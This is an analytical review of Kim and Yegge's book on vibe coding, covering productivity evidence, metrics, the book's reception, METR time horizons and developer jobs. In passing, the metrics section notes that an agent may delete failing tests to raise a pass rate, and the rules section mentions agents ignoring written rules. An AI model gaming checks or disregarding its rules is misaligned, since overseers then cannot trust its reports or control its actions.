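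METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, an article for start-up investors and founders, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were presumably more interested in AI than most.

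Together, the measurements suggest that a typical developer in early 2026 was creating less than twice as much value with AI, though saving far more time on particular tasks. Agents have improved a good deal since, so the gain is probably larger now. The qualification "at times" was well chosen, because readers who expect the claimed gain all the time will be disappointed.

### What a company has to change

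If some tasks go ten times as fast and the company gains 30%, most of the benefit is being lost. Kim and Yegge think the cause is how companies organise their software and approvals. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in a Fortune article on METR's first trial, likewise says that gains from technology in general require changes to the organisation, complementary investment and better-trained workers.

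The first thing a company must change is its software architecture. At Adidas, the happier teams had loosely coupled software, which they could change and release without involving other teams, and they got test results quickly. AI helped them more because writing code made up more of the time each change took. Suppose one team takes four days to write a change and one day to test and release it. If AI halves the writing time, the total falls from five days to three, a saving of 40%. Another team also writes for four days but then waits six for other teams and a shared round of tests. The same AI cuts its total from ten days to eight, a saving of only 20%, and the developers may well spend the extra time waiting.

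Kim and Yegge give a similar example from OpenAI. Alexander Embiricos, who works on its coding agent Codex, described an engineer who made rapid progress on a new system with AI. When the work moved into ChatGPT's large, undivided code base, the rate of commits fell sharply, even though the engineers and tools were the same.

Neither case isolates the effect of architecture, because newer code is usually also smaller and cleaner, and the Adidas teams weren't randomly assigned to their systems. But the mechanism is plausible, and modular software was worth having before AI. Modularising existing code is also the most expensive change on the list. A company with twenty years of tangled code can't do it in a quarter, although agents may help.

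Approvals are easier to change. In their guide to failures, Kim and Yegge describe "organizational process gridlock", in which several manual reviews and releases that take weeks cancel out the time agents save. They recommend a fast lane for low-risk changes, automatic security and compliance checks, and data to persuade managers that small releases are safe. DORA's findings on stability are a reason to get the automatic checks working before removing the manual ones.

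The queue may also move to later steps, such as code review and demonstrations. In the Tech Lead Journal interview, Kim says that product managers at the security company Exabeam could now contribute code but had trouble finding a developer to review it. Pal told Kim that some teams no longer had time to demonstrate everything they had built in two weeks.

Training, as well as the coding assistant itself, seems to have raised productivity at Booking.com, where some developers took to the assistant and others saw no use for it. Bruno Passos, who manages the company's developer tools, held workshops and hackathons (short events where people build something together) and taught developers to give the assistant clearer instructions and more relevant background. Those who learned this submitted up to 30% more merge requests.

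Chapter 19 of the book covers shared rules and standards for AI. Developers already keep a file of instructions for their agents, and sharing it lets other teams adopt rules that one team learned from painful experience, such as never deleting a failing test. Since agents sometimes ignore written rules, the important ones also need an automatic check.

Chapter 18 covers hiring. In the interview, Kim argues that if developers will use AI at work, they should use it in job interviews too, though he concedes that a company might hire someone on the strength of the AI's work. He also cites Stuart Pearce, a technology chief at the private equity firm Hg, who looks for people who specify and delegate well and will finish the last 5% themselves when the AI can't. These criteria at least cover the work that vibe coding leaves to people. An interviewer could also give the candidate some AI-written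 code with a hidden fault to find.

### Leaderboards and other measures

Chapter 18 also has a case study of a leaderboard. The introduction describes one at Sourcegraph that ranked staff by how many lines of code they had written in a week with Amp, the company's coding agent. The vice-president of finance came first, and developers across the company admired the result. The leaderboard evidently got people to try the tool, but it is a poor measure of productivity because it would make a finance executive the company's most productive programmer that week.

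In the publisher's measurement toolkit, Kim and Yegge warn that metrics should not "become goals in themselves". A public ranking does exactly that to a metric, on purpose. Several of the toolkit's own measures would also rise without any benefit to the company:

| Measure in the toolkit | How it can rise without a benefit |
|---|---|
| Commits per hour | Developers save the same work in smaller steps |
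| Agent utilisation rate | Agents run for longer, whatever they produce |
| Share of tests that pass | An agent deletes the tests that fail |
| Decisions made without external approval | Teams skip an approval they needed |
| Voluntary overtime on interesting problems | People work longer hours for the same result |

Commit counts are the clearest example, because the book tells developers to commit more often. A team that commits four times as often quadruples its score even if it builds nothing extra. Kim's own claims have the same weakness. He made 397 commits in thirty days while working on an earlier writing tool, and cites this as at least ten times what he could do before. Overtime is a worse problem because it can hide a drop in productivity. A team that delivers 10% more by working 20% longer is about 8% less productive per hour, but the toolkit would record it as faster and having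 more fun.

The toolkit includes better measures, such as customer satisfaction, feature delivery and technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder). Its quality checks also cover security flaws and slower performance. But it doesn't measure how often a release causes an outage or how long the service takes to recover. That omission is strange, because Kim helped make both measures famous and the damage DORA found was to stability.

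The plan for using the toolkit allows two weeks to record how a team performs before the changes begin. That is too short to measure outages, which may happen only a few times a year. A company the size of Adidas could get better evidence by giving agents to some randomly chosen teams several months before the others, then comparing the two groups on features delivered, outages and hours worked.

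## How have reviewers and later events judged the book?

Most readers liked the book, but those who already worked with coding agents often learned little from it. Of the 269 people who had rated it on Goodreads, 62% gave it four or five stars, and the average rating was about 3.8.

### Praise, a medal and independent reviews

Some of the praise comes from people close to the book. In the foreword, Amodei calls it "comprehensive and practical". Erika RS, who wrote one of the most detailed reviews on Goodreads, says she worked with Yegge for several years and discussed many of the ideas with him. The publisher advertises that Kim and Yegge won a gold medal at the 2026 Axiom Book Awards, but those awards are for business books, so the medal is weak evidence that the technical advice works.

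Briefly's *Trust the AI, says new coding manifesto by Kim and Yegge* summarises a review from The Register, a technology news site. The reviewer writes that Kim and Yegge want to persuade programmers that vibe coding "isn't madness", and lists its claimed benefits much as they do. The headline "Trust the AI" is odd, because Kim and Yegge tell developers to verify an agent's claims themselves. Briefly's summary also defines vibe coding as accepting changes without reviewing them. That is Karpathy's sense of the term, and Willison expected the book's title to cause this confusion.

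The most common complaint on Goodreads is that anyone who uses agents will work out most of the book's advice alone. One reviewer, Łukasz, says people don't need a book to learn to commit more often after an agent has wrecked their project. A reader commenting on an interview with Yegge in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, likewise didn't recommend the book to senior engineers who already have a way of working with AI. That reader had got mostly mediocre results from agents, though, so had not mastered them.

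Newcomers and sceptics got more out of it. Cayley, a developer who had doubted vibe coding, found the book "extremely helpful and motivating". Fer Prz followed the exercises in chapter 8 and in minutes made the sort of moving 3D object that had taken weeks at university. The host of a podcast by the software company CROZ (2025), who interviewed Yegge, was also sceptical until he read it. Erika RS recommends it to people in between, who have tried AI-assisted coding and want to get better at it, and that seems about right.

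Many reviewers found the book too long and repetitive, and several suspected, with good reason, that a language model had written much of it. In the introduction, Kim and Yegge say that Kim's writing tool processed over 71 million tokens while generating and ranking drafts. Nish, who had read about a third of the book, noted that Kim and Yegge also boasted of a tool for catching repeated ideas.

Chris Austin's review is the harshest on substance. He accuses Kim and Yegge of confirmation bias and objects to their calling DORA's unwelcome findings an "anomaly". He exaggerates when he says the book has nothing on security. He also says it has no advice on running an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do little damage) or limiting the commands it can use. His point about the missing advice is more serious, because a limit on commands would have kept Luke Burton's milling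 machine out of danger.

### Do agents now write most code?

Kim and Yegge report a growing expectation that agents will replace "a significant portion of coding by the end of 2026". In a footnote, they cite bolder forecasts from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who expected AI to write half of his company's code by 2026, and Amodei, who expected 100% by then.

The cautious version has come true, at least for programmers who adopted the tools. pbrazeale was using agents all the time by November 2025, and two months later agents wrote over 97% of his code. The change has spread well beyond enthusiasts like him. Shah and Oram (2026) report in *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* that by November 2026, AI was so widely used that open-source maintainers were complaining about the burden. Amodei's 100% was probably too high for the profession as a whole, since even pbrazeale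 still wrote a little code by hand.

The debate among programmers has also changed. Majors (2026) writes in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* that for most of 2025 they disagreed about whether AI could ever write good code. By September 2026, Ewerlöf (2026) was arguing in *Coding is NOT solved* against people who thought there was nothing left to solve. He accepts that producing code has become much cheaper, but says that owning software means understanding it, and that nobody can hand that understanding over to an AI.

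### How long can an agent work alone?

In chapter 4, Kim and Yegge imagine asking an AI sous chef to prepare a five-course meal for an important client, walking away, and returning the next day to find everything ready. In mid-2025 they thought that kind of trust was "a long way off", but they expected that to change because the length of task that AI could "reliably complete" had doubled every seven months since 2019.

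That figure comes from METR, which estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model will usually complete the short ones and fail the very long ones. Its *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, so "reliably" is the wrong word. Horizons are shorter at an 80% success rate, though they still grow exponentially, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

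Even an 80% success rate is low for a job with several parts. An agent that gets each of five courses right 80% of the time will get the whole meal right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming a mistake in one course doesn't affect the others.

Progress has been much faster than the book assumed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and at the book's pace it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

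The exact lengths are uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% whatever he changed. The horizons were less stable, and would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human times had a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people. With an error that large, the 27-hour horizon could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

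A bigger doubt is whether the tests resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam tested extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, but gaps that large are hard to dismiss.

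AI also remains weaker on tasks where someone has to judge what a good result is. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So "a long way off" was too pessimistic for long programming tasks that a computer can check, but a better forecast for the client's dinner, because no automatic test can decide whether the client will enjoy it.

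### Ten agents per developer

Kim and Yegge write that "in the not-too-distant future" each developer will have ten or more AI assistants. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Yegge said he prefers many agents working together, like a swarm of ants in nature, and argued that toolmakers risk building one very capable agent, the equivalent of the world's biggest ant. He also predicted a new kind of programming environment for coordinating the agents, more approachable than a text terminal.

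On 1 January 2026 Yegge released Gas Town, his own program for running many coding agents together. Three days later, in *The Future of Coding Agents*, he described it as "Super fast, very fun, very powerful, definitely sloppy". The book's list of benefits, FAAFO, doesn't include "better" either. He called Gas Town "just barely smart enough" and expected it to become far more capable that year as the models and tools improved.

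Gas Town shows that Yegge took the forecast seriously, but it doesn't show that running ten agents had become normal. In a February 2026 Goodreads review of *Vibe Coding*, Maya Senen wrote that someone with a fair amount of practice might be running "two to three agents". Another reviewer, ernie, liked the book's account of feedback at different timescales but doubted that running many agents in parallel suited anything beyond prototypes and hobby projects.

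Senen thought the main obstacle was the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. In the book, Burton paid $50 for about two hours of Claude Code while he built a tool for his milling machine. At that rate, ten agents would cost $250 an hour, which a company might happily pay but a hobbyist would not. This is a rough estimate, because prices and usage vary a great deal.

More agents also produce more code to review, and people still disagree about whether developers can stop reading it. When some readers thought Majors was telling everyone to release unread code immediately, she replied that she wasn't doing that and they shouldn't either. Ewerlöf makes exceptions for proofs of concept, software for one's own use and, with some irony, cyberattacks, where the risk falls on somebody else, but not for production-grade software.

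### Will there be more jobs for developers?

Chapter 5 has a section headed "There Will Be More Developer Jobs, Not Fewer", an argument that came up in a conversation between Kim, Yegge and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. People expected high-level languages, which are closer to English or algebra than to machine instructions, to put assembly programmers out of work. They later said the same of Visual Basic and of tools that needed little or no code. Each time, easier programming led to more software, new industries and more programmers. HTML, the language of web pages, was far simpler than C++, and the web created millions of programming jobs.

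The book also uses photography as a precedent. Professionals scoffed at digital cameras, then smartphones made everyone an amateur photographer, and people took nearly two trillion photographs in 2024. Kim and Yegge argue that demand for professional images grew too. They expect software to become just as common, but think experts will still be needed to write it for things like aircraft and medical scanners.

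But the number of photographs, two trillion, doesn't show how many people are paid to take them. Most people take their own pictures for free, and Kim and Yegge don't say how the number of professional photographers changed. Similarly, if office workers build their own small programs, the amount of software could grow enormously without any more people earning a living as developers.

Kim and Yegge's productivity claims make their forecast of growing developer employment harder to believe. If 100 developers produce all the software that customers will pay for, and AI doubles what each can produce, 50 could meet the same demand. Employment would then grow only if demand more than doubled. If AI made developers ten times as productive, demand would have to grow more than tenfold. That is possible, since cheaper software would make many small projects worthwhile, but a few precedents don't show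 that it will happen. With the smaller gains that METR's survey found, demand wouldn't have to grow as much for employment to rise.

Agents also differ from earlier tools because they can find and fix faults by themselves, whereas a compiler translated what a programmer had written. Kim and Yegge quote Mat Velloso of Meta, who finds chess reassuring because a person working with an AI could beat an AI alone. That was true for a while, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

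In the foreword, Amodei makes the more careful argument that people will keep a comparative advantage for a long time even if AI becomes better at nearly everything, because it will still make sense for them to set goals and help an AI that is stuck. This is a reason to expect some work for people, but we can't infer from it how many developers companies will employ or what they will pay them.

The steep rise in GitHub pull requests so far fits the forecast's first half, that there would be more software. It isn't evidence for the second half, because agents may account for the increase.

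### What happens to junior developers?

Yegge's forecast for juniors has changed since his June 2024 essay, "The Death of the Junior Developer". He told Kim in a talk that he had worked out the essay's argument only by going back to programming himself. The essay argued that AI is best at the small, self-contained tasks juniors used to learn on, so a senior engineer with an AI could do them without a junior.

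In the book, Kim and Yegge say they had overlooked that everyone else in a company would use AI too. Their example is Daniel, a designer who was frustrated by a missing feature and built it himself, with tests. They expect juniors to help such people and fit their work into the main code, much as a junior doctor might support field medics.

There is certainly work of this kind to do, since the open-source maintainers have more contributions than they can handle and Exabeam's product managers struggled to find developers to review theirs. But it is less clear that companies will hire juniors for it. Judging whether somebody else's code is safe to merge takes experience, which juniors used to gain from the small tasks that agents now do. A company could also give the job to a senior engineer with an AI reviewer, which is Yegge's reasoning in his original essay.

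A blogger at Perception Theory argues that nobody has predicted AI's effect on programmers more accurately than Yegge, often months ahead. That praise is fair for his predictions about agents. But he has now predicted both that AI would cut out junior programmers and that it would give them a new role, so his record doesn't show which prediction to believe.

### A world economy that doubles every year

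Chapter 5 also discusses a claim by some economists and AI researchers that AI could make the world economy grow by 100% a year. Kim and Yegge compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when by their figures annual growth rose from about 0.01% to between 1% and 2%, a 100- to 200-fold increase. A rise from today's 2–3% to 100% would be proportionally smaller. They treat the idea as a possibility rather than a prediction, and mention limits on resources and energy as well as political resistance. Comparing ratios makes the scenario look less extreme than it is, because ten years of such growth would make the economy about a thousand times larger.
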